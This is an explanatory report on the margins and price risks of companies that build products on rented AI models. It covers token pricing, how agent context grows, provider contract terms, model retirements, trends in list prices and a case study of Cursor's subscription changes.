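# Businesses Built on Other Companies' AI Models: Margins, Dependence and Price Risk

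## How a company that rents its AI model makes or loses money

Many companies sell software that depends on artificial intelligence they neither built nor own. A model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains a large language model (a program that takes in text and produces text or computer code in reply) and sells access to it. An application company builds a product, such as a coding tool or a legal assistant, that sends requests to the provider's servers through an API (an interface between one company's programs and another's). The provider bills the application company for what it uses, and the application company charges its customers, often a fixed sum each month. Whether the application company makes money depends first on the gap between what its customers pay and what the provider charges.

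Companies that rent AI models have few suppliers. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held almost 90% of a $37 billion market for enterprise customers at the end of 2025. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

The simplest intermediary resells access to the model itself. Amazon and Google, for instance, offer Anthropic's Claude models on their cloud platforms and bill the customers themselves. A reseller adds convenience, such as one bill or one login for several makers' models, but it has little room for a markup because its customers can look up the provider's own price. It also needs the provider's consent. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may build products on Claude but may not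 resell access without approval, and OpenAI forbids customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts.

Other companies add a model to software they already sell. ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to run their internal operations, signed a three-year deal in January 2026 to put OpenAI's models into its platforms. According to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026), the deal's final value depends on how many of ServiceNow's customers use the models, though the Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had also committed to a certain amount of revenue. Such a company can pay the model bill from its existing subscriptions, at least while use stays modest.

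A company that sells an agent is more exposed, because the model does much of the work the customer is paying for and every task adds to the cost of using it. An agent takes a goal from the user, such as fixing a fault in a program, and works through it in many steps, searching files, running commands and checking the results. Cursor, a coding tool that Brookings describes as built largely on Anthropic's models, is one example.

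### Tokens, and why agents use so many

Providers measure use in tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. Anthropic's *Pricing* page equates one token with about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Output tokens (everything the model writes) cost more than input tokens (everything the application sends), usually five or six times as much on current price lists. The model can process input tokens together but has to produce output tokens one at a time.

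A third price applies to cached input. If a request opens with text that the provider recently processed, the provider can reuse the stored result and charge less for that part. Anthropic generally charges a tenth of the input price for these tokens, and less on some newer models. Storing the text for five minutes costs 25% more than the input price, and storing it for an hour costs double the input price. A single reuse saves enough to cover the five-minute surcharge. As OpenAI explains, the total bill is the sum of each type of token multiplied by its rate.

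This matters more for agents than for chat because a language model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include all the information the model needs. A short question needs very little. At $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a request with 500 tokens in and 500 out costs less than two cents. An agent makes a new request at every step, and each one normally repeats the instructions, the files opened so far, the commands already run and their results.

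The growth is easy to work out. Suppose an agent starts with S tokens of context and adds d tokens at each step. Over n requests the model processes

total input = nS + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens, so the repeated part grows with the square of the number of steps. Take an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds about 8,600 at each step. By its eighth request the context has reached 80,000 tokens, but the eight requests together contain 400,000. Only 80,000 of those are new. The other 320,000 are repeats, and the cached price exists for them. Sixteen steps instead of eight would bring the total to about 1.35 million.

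Tools add to the context quickly. Anthropic bills tool results as input and estimates an average web page at 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at 125,000. An agent that opens one paper early on may therefore pay for it again in every later request, at either the cached or the full rate. Just making a web browser available to the model adds about 6,600 tokens to a request. Anthropic gives a more modest example, in which a one-hour coding session on its Claude Opus 5 model uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 71 cents, or 53 cents if most of the input comes from the cache. Both figures include eight cents for running time.

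### The margin on a $20 subscription

Ordinary software, by contrast, is expensive to write, but each additional subscriber adds only a small cost for storage and server time. If that cost is 50 cents a month on a $20 subscription, the company keeps 97.5% of the price, and a customer who uses the program all day costs it little more than one who never logs in.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If model use is the only direct cost, then for a subscription at a fixed monthly price

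m = 1 − (tasks × cost per task) / price

where m is the margin and "tasks" means the number that a subscriber runs in a month. The cost per task comes from the token prices. Take the eight-step agent above, with 80,000 fresh input tokens, 320,000 cached ones and 10,000 tokens of output, at illustrative prices of $5, $0.50 and $30 per million. The fresh input costs $0.40, the cached input $0.16 and the output $0.30, or $0.86 in all. (These were also the actual rates for "chat-latest", one of the models on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, in November 2026.) Without the cached rate the same task would cost $2.30.

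A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan who runs ten tasks a month costs the company $8.60, which leaves a margin of 57%. A subscriber who runs thirty costs $25.80, for a margin of −29%. The plan breaks even at about 23 tasks a month, or roughly one every working day.

A flat price charges every subscriber the same, however much they use the agent. Suppose 80% run ten tasks a month and 20% run sixty. The average is twenty tasks, which cost the company $17.20, and the margin is 14%. Each light user brings in $11.40 after model costs, but each heavy user loses the company $31.60, and these losses offset most of what the light users contribute. If heavy users rose to about 27% of subscribers, the margin would fall to zero. A company can therefore lose its margin without any change in prices if its heaviest users give the agent more work.

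Small charges on the provider's price list also matter at this margin. The example leaves out any charge for storing text in the cache. If Anthropic's 25% surcharge for this applied to all 80,000 fresh tokens, the task would cost $0.96 and the average margin would drop from 14% to 4%.

The effect of a change in the supplier's prices follows from the formula. Model costs take up a share 1 − m of revenue. If every token price rises by a fraction r, that share becomes (1 − m)(1 + r), and the new margin is

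m′ = m − r(1 − m).

The margin falls by (1 − m) times the percentage rise. For the company with a 14% margin, a 20% rise cuts the margin by 0.86 × 20, or about 17 percentage points, to −3%. A company with an 80% margin would lose four points from the same increase. Thin margins are more fragile than they look because they start smaller and also fall by more points for the same increase.

| Tasks per subscriber each month | Model cost | Margin on $20 | Margin after a 20% rise in token prices |
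|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $8.60 | 57% | 48% |
| 30 | $25.80 | −29% | −55% |
| 60 | $51.60 | −158% | −210% |
| 80% run 10, 20% run 60 | $17.20 | 14% | −3% |

Price cuts can raise margins. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's strongest generally available model at a fifth less than the version before it. A million input tokens went from $10 to $8 and a million output tokens from $50 to $40, and the price of cached input also fell by a fifth. If a company's costs fell by 20% and nothing else changed, a 14% margin would rise to 31%.

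The calculation holds everything else constant, which is rarely realistic. It assumes no pass-through, meaning that the company keeps its own price the same when its costs change. To get back to a 14% margin after the 20% rise, the company would have to charge $24 instead of $20. The calculation also assumes that subscribers run the same number of tasks and that each task takes the same number of tokens. It leaves out all other direct costs, such as the company's own servers, payment fees and customer support, so a real company with these model costs would have a lower margin than the table shows.

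The company can also save money by routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. At OpenAI's November 2026 list prices, the same task would cost $1.62 on GPT-6 Astra and less than two cents on GPT-6 Luna, before any charge for storing text in the cache. But the cheaper model may fail at the task, and customers who pay for an agent tend to give it difficult ones.

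### What the provider controls

A provider controls the price of its model, how much a customer can buy, and whether the customer can use it at all, although the discussion so far has taken the price as given and the supply as unlimited. The standard contracts cover all three, but large customers can negotiate their own terms.

Anthropic's customers pay its published rates unless they have agreed otherwise, and Anthropic may change those rates on 30 days' notice. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement sets the period at fourteen days after posting. A version dated January 1, 2026 has since replaced it. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, quotes the newer version's clauses on refunds and on leaving after a cut in service, and these match the old wording. Under either notice period, an application company that has sold annual subscriptions at a fixed price may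 have to absorb a supplier's price increase for eleven months before it can raise its own prices.

A customer can get a better price by promising to spend more. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, a customer cannot cancel a minimum commitment, and OpenAI may withdraw discounts if the customer later reduces it. If the contract ends early, the customer must immediately pay the rest of the commitment, unless it ended the contract because OpenAI breached it. A discount tied to a commitment improves the margin on each task, but the application company still owes the committed amount if its subscribers leave.

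Rate limits cap the quantity a customer can use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page describes them as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", so a customer on standard terms has no assurance of getting even that amount. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, from $500 on the lowest standard tier to $200,000 on the highest. A customer that reaches its cap loses access until the first of the next month unless it obtains a higher cap. At $0.86 a task and twenty tasks per subscriber, $200,000 a month is enough for about 11,600 subscribers. A company with more subscribers than that needs a custom arrangement.

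The limits per minute are tighter for the strongest models. On the highest standard tier, a customer can send Anthropic's Fable models 4 million uncached input tokens a minute, enough for fifty of the example's tasks, compared with 10 million for its other current models. Customers who want reserved capacity have to arrange it with Anthropic's sales team. Even then, a model can become unavailable. Anthropic's Fable page lists an announcement apologizing to customers for an interruption in access to Claude Fable 5, followed by another saying that it had restored access.

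The provider's broadest power is to decide who may use its models and for what. An application company has to follow the provider's usage policy and make sure its own users do, and Anthropic may suspend the company's access over a violation by any one of them. Anthropic's safeguards also divert many questions on biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, which matters a good deal to anyone selling a product in those fields. OpenAI does not promise in its *Service terms* (2026) that test versions will ever become generally available or run without interruption.

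Both providers also restrict competition. OpenAI forbids customers, with some exceptions, to use its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. This rules out one obvious way to stop renting, which is to train a replacement on the provider's best answers. Anthropic's rule also covers training, but it is broader: a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". Brookings reads this as covering applications, so Anthropic could treat a coding, legal or financial tool built on Claude as a breach. The same terms expressly allow customers to power their own products with Claude, so the clause is hard to read as a ban on applications in general. But Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, and has released tools for legal and financial work. With each new product of that kind, more customers might count as competitors,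 and Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rule.

Providers also retire models. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 as retired except on two cloud platforms. Companies that used either model through Anthropic's own API have had to switch to another, retest their products and pay whatever the new model costs. Companies that have fine-tuned a model, or adapted it to their own data, have more to lose. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

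Finally, the provider can end the contract. Anthropic may do so for any reason on 30 days' notice, while a customer may leave at any time. Anthropic may also suspend service if supplying a customer would cause a "material increase in the cost of providing the Services", which shifts some of its cost risk to customers. The termination clause in OpenAI's May 2025 text is narrower and requires an unremedied breach, insolvency or the end of the other party's business. Neither provider owes much to a customer that loses access. Anthropic accepts no liability for a suspension. For other claims, both companies generally exclude lost profits and limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

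## What model providers have charged, and why bills rose while prices fell

Two measures of AI prices are often confused. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as the lowest price for matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, has fallen steeply. The list price of the best models on sale has fallen, risen and then partly fallen back. An application company's bill depends on both prices and on how much it uses the models.

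### The price of a fixed level of ability

The best-known estimate of how fast prices fell comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Appenzeller chose a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and found the cheapest model that reached it each month, averaging input and output prices where they differed. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024. Appenzeller warned that some developers may have trained their models on the exam's questions, which would make cheap models look better than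 they are.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, repeated the exercise on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, which ends in early 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue.

Both estimates compare prices per token, but what a customer wants is a finished answer. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, can use many more tokens to produce one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price at the time. They then fitted the equation

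log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time,

in which β₂ measures how fast the cost of a given score changes. Between April 2024 and November 2025 that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year, among models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The rate varied a good deal with ability. On the science questions, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest band only 1.7-fold.

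Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figure. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a very rough range of five- to tenfold a year and calls the group's earlier estimate poor evidence, partly because it left out reasoning models. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. But GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell about threefold instead of ninefold.

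*Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an update by the venture firm Wing, estimates that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell about 300-fold from March 2023 to 2026. That is roughly fivefold a year, which fits the same range, although the article gives the figure as tenfold.

Better algorithms are the largest cause of the decline, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they cut prices about threefold a year. Hardware contributes less, with a dollar spent on AI chips buying about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Competition probably accounts for some of the rest, since prices fell a little faster for proprietary models, whose makers can charge a markup, than for open-weight models, which any company can host.

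A company gets the full saving only if it keeps using models of the same ability year after year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. At the middle tier's rate, a company that always buys a current mid-tier model saves about 36% a year, compared with the 80% to 90% implied by a five- to tenfold fall.

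### The list price of the leading models

The table below gives one blended price per million tokens for each model, assuming three input tokens for every output token. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, a blended price of $37.50. Figures up to the end of 2024 are Epoch AI's. Later figures apply the same weights to list prices from Anthropic and OpenAI or, for OpenAI's older models, to prices recorded by the tracking site UsagePricing (2026) and the news site TestingCatalog. For the open-weight models of July 2026, the table gives the output price as an upper limit on the blended price.

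| Date | Model | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $30.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | $3.50 |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | $0.48 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $30.00 |
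| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $3.44 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $10.00 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $4.81 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $5.63 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $11.25 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $20.00 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | under $0.87 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | under $15.00 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $20.00 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $16.00 |

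OpenAI's flagship became about eleven times cheaper between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then nearly six times more expensive in thirteen months. Each increase came with a new model. GPT-5.2 cost 40% more than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in late 2025, but added a more expensive line in June 2026. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the previous flagship, according to Yellow's *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*.

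Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI had priced its new model the same as Anthropic's Fable. The news site Forkast interpreted this as a deliberate move by both companies to protect their margins before going public. Matching prices alone can't establish that, and Anthropic cut Fable's price by a fifth that autumn.

The price of near-best performance falls quickly. Within two months of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic released Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 "at half the price" (quoted in eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*). OpenAI said in September that its GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*. But customers have to switch models to benefit. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that providers of proprietary models tend not to change the prices of older ones.

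### Why the bill can rise anyway

An application company's model bill is

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × average price per token,

where the average price depends on the list prices and on the company's choice of models. A cut in list prices lowers only the last term, and the other changes can easily outweigh it.

A hypothetical company runs 100,000 tasks a month at 50,000 tokens each on a model that costs $4 per million tokens, while the best model costs $20. Over the next year, both prices halve. The company turns its product into an agent that uses three times as many tokens per task, it sends half its tasks to the best model, and its users run 50% more tasks.

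| Change | Effect on the bill | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | $20,000 |
| Both list prices halve | × 0.5 | $10,000 |
| Tokens per task triple | × 3 | $30,000 |
| Half the tasks move to the best model | × 3 | $90,000 |
| Tasks grow by half | × 1.5 | $135,000 |

The bill is now almost seven times as large, although every list price has halved. The growth in tasks does no harm if it comes from new subscribers whose fees cover their costs. The problem is the cost per task, which has risen from 20 cents to 90. For a subscriber who pays $20 and runs twenty tasks a month, that increase cuts the margin from 80% to 10%.

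There is plenty of evidence that companies face something like this, but it is mostly informal. The Information reported that OpenAI's price for GPT-4's level of ability had dropped by more than 85%, yet developers of AI applications still complained that models were too expensive. Crystal Huang, a partner at the investment firm GV, explained that providers can charge more for each new top model than for older ones, sometimes dozens of times more. The investor's blog SaaStr describes a company with $100 million in annual recurring revenue that expected to add $6 million in model costs, or six points of margin, within a year to get ahead of its competitors. SaaStr also says that tokens per task have grown 10 to 100 times since December 2023, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

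Stronger evidence comes from benchmarks, where Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Running costs rose because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. About half the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per run.

Tokens per task can also fall. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. That should lower the bill for a fixed task, as it did in the FrontierMath example. But users who find that an agent can do a small job tend to give it a larger one, and more efficient models don't prevent that.

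A company controls its choice of model more directly than any other part of its bill. Cursor priced building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with a combination of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor sells the cheaper combination, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example.

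### Can a company stay on the old model?

In 2024 *Falling LLM token prices and what they mean for AI companies* advised developers to design for where the technology was going, since token prices would keep falling. That is good advice for a company whose product can stay the same, but the usual objection is that no product can, because rivals will offer the newest model and users will ask for it.

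This reply is too sweeping. It probably holds for coding tools, whose users notice when a model fails, but plenty of customers accept less than the best. Coinbase's chief executive said in June 2026 that the company had halved its AI spending by steering staff towards Chinese open-weight models, and DoorDash sends what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to one of them, ChinaTechNews reports. Both companies, however, found cheap new models rather than staying on old ones.

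Model retirements are harder to avoid. The schedule in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a customer notice in Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* together show that Claude models are available for one to two years.

| Model | Version dated | Retirement date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | February 19, 2026 | 16 months |
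| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | not before August 5, 2026 | at least 12 months |

After a model's retirement date, Anthropic's servers reject any request for it. Anthropic once promised at least six months' notice but later reduced the minimum to 60 days, which is exactly what users of Claude 3 Haiku got. Make, which sells software for automating office work, had to warn customers that any workflow using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working unless they picked a replacement.

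Being forced to change models does not always raise costs. Make recommended that Sonnet 4 users switch to Sonnet 4.6, which had the same list price, and companies leaving Opus 4 could choose a newer Opus at a third of the price. But Claude 3 Haiku users had been paying a blended 50 cents per million tokens, and the only Haiku model Anthropic still offered through its own API in April 2026 was Haiku 4.5, at $2.00. To avoid paying four times as much, they had to switch to another provider. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 at a blended 20 cents six months later, but a company with thin margins might not have survived that long at the higher price.

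Open-weight models are safer in this respect. Their makers may stop hosting them, but any other company can carry on.

### Increases without a higher list price

Providers choose how to divide text into tokens, and that choice affects the bill. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the program that divides the text. Anthropic says in a notice that it may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, and a later version of the notice gives about 30%. In Anthropic's documentation, the standard description of its text editor tool takes up 745 tokens on older models and 974 on newer ones, 31% more.

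Opus's new tokenizer splits the same text into about 30% more tokens, and the list price per token did not change, so the text became about 30% more expensive to process. If all its token costs rose by 30%, the company in the previous section would go from a 14% margin to −12%. Anthropic later cut the Opus price from $5 to $4 per million input tokens, but this did not quite make up for the change. Text that came to a million tokens under the old tokenizer now comes to about 1.3 million and costs about $5.20. Anthropic says the new tokenizer helps the models perform better, so customers may get something for the extra tokens, but they still can't compare the cost of two models by list price alone.

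Long prompts can also raise the price. OpenAI charges twice the usual input rate and one and a half times the usual output rate for them. On Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges five times as much for any request with more than 100,000 tokens of input, even if most of that input comes from the cache. The agent in the previous section's example would exceed that limit at its eleventh request. This surcharge may help explain why eChai Ventures lists Haiku 5.5 as only about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5, although its basic list price is 90% lower.

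Some prices are temporary. Anthropic launched one model at $2 and $10 per million tokens and announced that the rates would rise by half after August 31, 2026. OpenAI guaranteed a promotional price on GPT-5.6 Sol only until November 21. A company that bases its subscription price on such a rate risks higher costs after a known date.

Hidden changes can also favour the customer. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens on Fable 5.2, a fifth of the rate on Fable 5. The eight-step coding task from the previous section sends 320,000 cached tokens, so its cost drops by 32%, from $1.62 to $1.10, though the list price fell by only 20%.

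### Will providers have to raise prices?

Providers have spent so much on computing that some analysts expect them to charge more. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports an estimate by Will Sommer of the research firm Gartner that AI companies need close to $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2029 to justify investment in data centres. Gartner calculated that with a 10% profit on each token, the number of tokens sold would have to grow at least 50,000-fold by 2030. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said companies can absorb the costs while venture capital lasts or pass them on to customers.

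Anthropic's accounts complicate the forecast. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, or about 60% of revenue. Yet *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), citing analyses of Anthropic's prospectus, gives a gross margin between 65% and 85%, depending on how payments to cloud partners and the cost of free users are counted. If these figures are right, Anthropic is not selling tokens at a loss overall. The pressure to charge more comes from the cost of training and expansion, which higher sales could also cover. A supplier with margins like these could also cut prices if its rivals forced it to.

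The opposing forecast is that open-weight models will force prices down. Patience argues that they can set the price without winning market share, because a customer can always threaten to switch to one. ChinaTechNews, citing Fortune, put July 2026 prices per million output tokens at $50 for Claude Fable, $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fable cost 57 times as much as DeepSeek. By November Anthropic had lowered Fable's price to $40, which was still 46 times DeepSeek's July rate.

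List prices understate the competition, because providers also give tokens away. The chief executive of Pylon, a customer-support company, estimated that it had received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one vendor in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell flat-rate plans for their own products that can cost far less than the same use through the API.

The best data on what customers actually pay comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Nicolas compares average prices there in January and October 2026. The price per million tokens fell from $1.21 to $0.52 for proprietary models and from $0.28 to $0.084 for open-weight models. Both declines fit the second forecast, but proprietary models went from 4.3 times the price of open-weight models to 6.2 times. In October, open-weight models supplied about 70% of the tokens, while proprietary models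 accounted for 72% of spending. These averages do not measure price cuts alone, because they also shift when buyers move to smaller models or use the cache more. OpenRouter's customers are probably also quicker to switch models than most, since they chose a marketplace built for comparing them.

So far the cap on prices has been weak for the most capable models. In Gundlach and colleagues' benchmark data, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, but proprietary models held most of the highest scores. Switching can also be difficult. A Gartner analyst warned that companies that admit to using a Chinese model may face suspicion from buyers, and in July 2026 Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms did not yet offer the Chinese models in question. An application company that needs the best model for its tasks can only threaten to move to another proprietary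 provider, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were charging the same price.

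## Cursor and the cost of selling flat subscriptions

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing software, with an AI agent that can do much of the writing. Anysphere, a start-up usually called Cursor, launched it in 2023. In *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) estimates that Cursor's yearly revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in about twelve months. By March 2026 its revenue was running at $2.7 billion a year. During at least part of that growth, Cursor spent more on serving its customers than they paid. In August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, bought it for $60 billion in stock.

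### From 500 requests to $20 of model use

Until June 2025, Cursor's main plan for individuals, Pro, cost $20 a month and included 500 fast responses from advanced models. Subscribers who used those up could continue without limit in a slower queue, according to FinTech Weekly's *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Pricing Shift*. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes a company blog post that says each request to Anthropic's Sonnet models used two of the 500, so a developer who used only Sonnet got 250. A staff reply in Cursor's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A* confirms that extra requests cost a fixed 4 cents each. At that rate, the monthly allowance was worth $20, the same as the subscription price.

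The plan capped the number of requests but not their size. Renaming one variable and reorganising a whole program each counted as one request, even though the second might take an agent dozens of steps. Cursor's blog post gave this as the reason for changing the plan. Most subscribers' costs had stayed fairly constant, but newer models could use more tokens on longer tasks, and the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones.

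On June 16, 2025, Cursor announced a $200 plan, Ultra, with 20 times the usage of Pro. In the same post, Cursor promised to make Pro "more generous" by moving it to an "unlimited-with-rate-limits model". An agent could make any number of tool calls (actions such as searching files or running commands) within one request. Existing subscribers could keep the 500-request limit. Cursor gave no figure for the new rate limits in the post.

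Two clarifications followed. Cursor explained in *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* that Pro had moved "from request limits to compute limits" and that every subscriber would get at least $20 of model use a month at API prices. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Addresses Pricing Confusion With Apology, Refunds, and New Transparency Measures*, Cursor revised its original announcement on June 30 and published a fuller explanation on July 4. Cursor (2025) did not set out the terms concisely until then. Subscribers got $20 of leading models at API prices, could buy more at cost, and had unlimited use of Tab, which completes code as the developer types, and Auto, a form of routing in which Cursor picks the model.

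| | Pro before June 16, 2025 | Pro afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20 | $20 |
| Included use of leading models | 500 fast requests | $20 of tokens at API prices |
| Typical requests, Claude Sonnet 4 | 250 | about 225 |
| Typical requests, other models | 500 | about 550 (Gemini) or 650 (GPT-4.1) |
| Once the allowance runs out | Slower requests without limit, or 4 cents for each fast one | More tokens at API prices, or Auto without limit |

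The change cost subscribers who made typical Sonnet requests about 10% of their fast allowance, while users of Gemini or GPT-4.1 gained. *Cursor's 500 requests => "unlimited" => 225 requests*, a blog post from Kilo, which has a rival coding tool, called it a halving of what Cursor had promised. That overstates the cut, because Sonnet requests had already counted double. Subscribers with large requests lost far more. A typical Sonnet 4 request used about 9 cents of the $20, so a developer whose requests cost ten times that would run out after 22. Subscribers also lost the slower queue, which had let them keep using a model of their choice at no extra charge, unless they stayed on the old plan.

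Most of the trouble came from the word "unlimited", which many subscribers took to cover every model, when it covered only Auto. One wrote on Cursor's forum that they had sent the agent large amounts of code and told it to try harder whenever it failed, believing this cost nothing. The same person had never come close to using up the 500 requests when the limit was clearly stated. Others complained that the terms had changed in the middle of a billing month, that the usage display was hard to find, or that they had paid $40 to $60 in unexpected charges. Forum complaints don't measure how common these problems were, and Cursor said that the vast majority of Pro subscribers did not run out of included use.

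Cursor apologised for how it communicated the change but did not reverse it. It offered full refunds to anyone who had paid unexpected charges between June 16 and July 4 and asked for the money by email. Subscribers who stayed on the old plan kept their slower queue but lost the fixed 4-cent price for extra requests.

The new plan moved much of the price risk onto subscribers without changing the $20 they paid. The same subscription would buy half as many requests if a provider doubled the price of a model, and a third as many if a new model used three times as many tokens per request. Passing on higher costs by reducing the number of requests is harder for customers to notice than raising the monthly fee.

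However, it did not make Cursor's margins safe. At list prices, a subscriber who used the whole allowance cost the company $20, leaving no profit. Cursor sold extra use at cost, so any profit had to come from discounts or from people who used less than they had paid for. It also bore the risk on Auto and gave away a good deal of model use beyond the allowance. One Pro subscriber reported seeing a message that they had saved $200 on API use that month, which implies a margin of around −900% at list prices.

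Ultra was a bigger risk. It cost $200 a month and included twenty times Pro's allowance, which came to at least $400 of model use, as one forum user more or less pointed out. Cursor said that long-term agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had made the plan possible. If every Ultra subscriber had used the full allowance, Cursor would have needed a discount of at least half off list prices to break even.

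### Why individuals cost more than they paid

The losses continued that summer. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025), published in the newsletter Newcomer on August 10, 2025, cited people familiar with the figures who said Cursor's gross margin was negative. The article gave no percentage because the margin changed from week to week and varied widely by type of customer. Ordinary subscription software companies routinely have gross margins of 70% to 80%.

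Cursor lost the most on a subset of individual developers whose very heavy use left it with large bills from Anthropic. Its margins on business customers were far better. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, Forbes later also found that Cursor lost money on consumer subscriptions and made a profit on business plans.

Dotan attributes the difference to how businesses pay. They buy a seat for each developer and also pay for what the developers consume, so heavy use brings in revenue as well as costs. In the first section's example, a developer's sixty coding tasks a month cost $51.60, far more than a flat $20 plan brings in. Cursor's Teams plan started at $40 a seat in June 2026, according to the website Amplifying. If that price includes $20 of model use, which is an assumption, and Cursor bills the rest at cost, the employer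 pays $71.60 for the same sixty tasks and Cursor keeps $20, a margin of 28%. If the developer runs only ten tasks, the margin is 79%. Under any plan of this kind, heavy use lowers the margin but doesn't cause a loss.

Individual and business subscribers probably also differ in how much they use the product. Developers who pay for a coding agent themselves usually intend to use it, and the heaviest users gain most from a flat price. An employer may buy seats for a whole department, including staff who rarely open the program. Cursor has therefore pushed into business sales, where The Decoder reports that contracts take longer to close but customers are less likely to leave. Its business customers include Meta and Nvidia.

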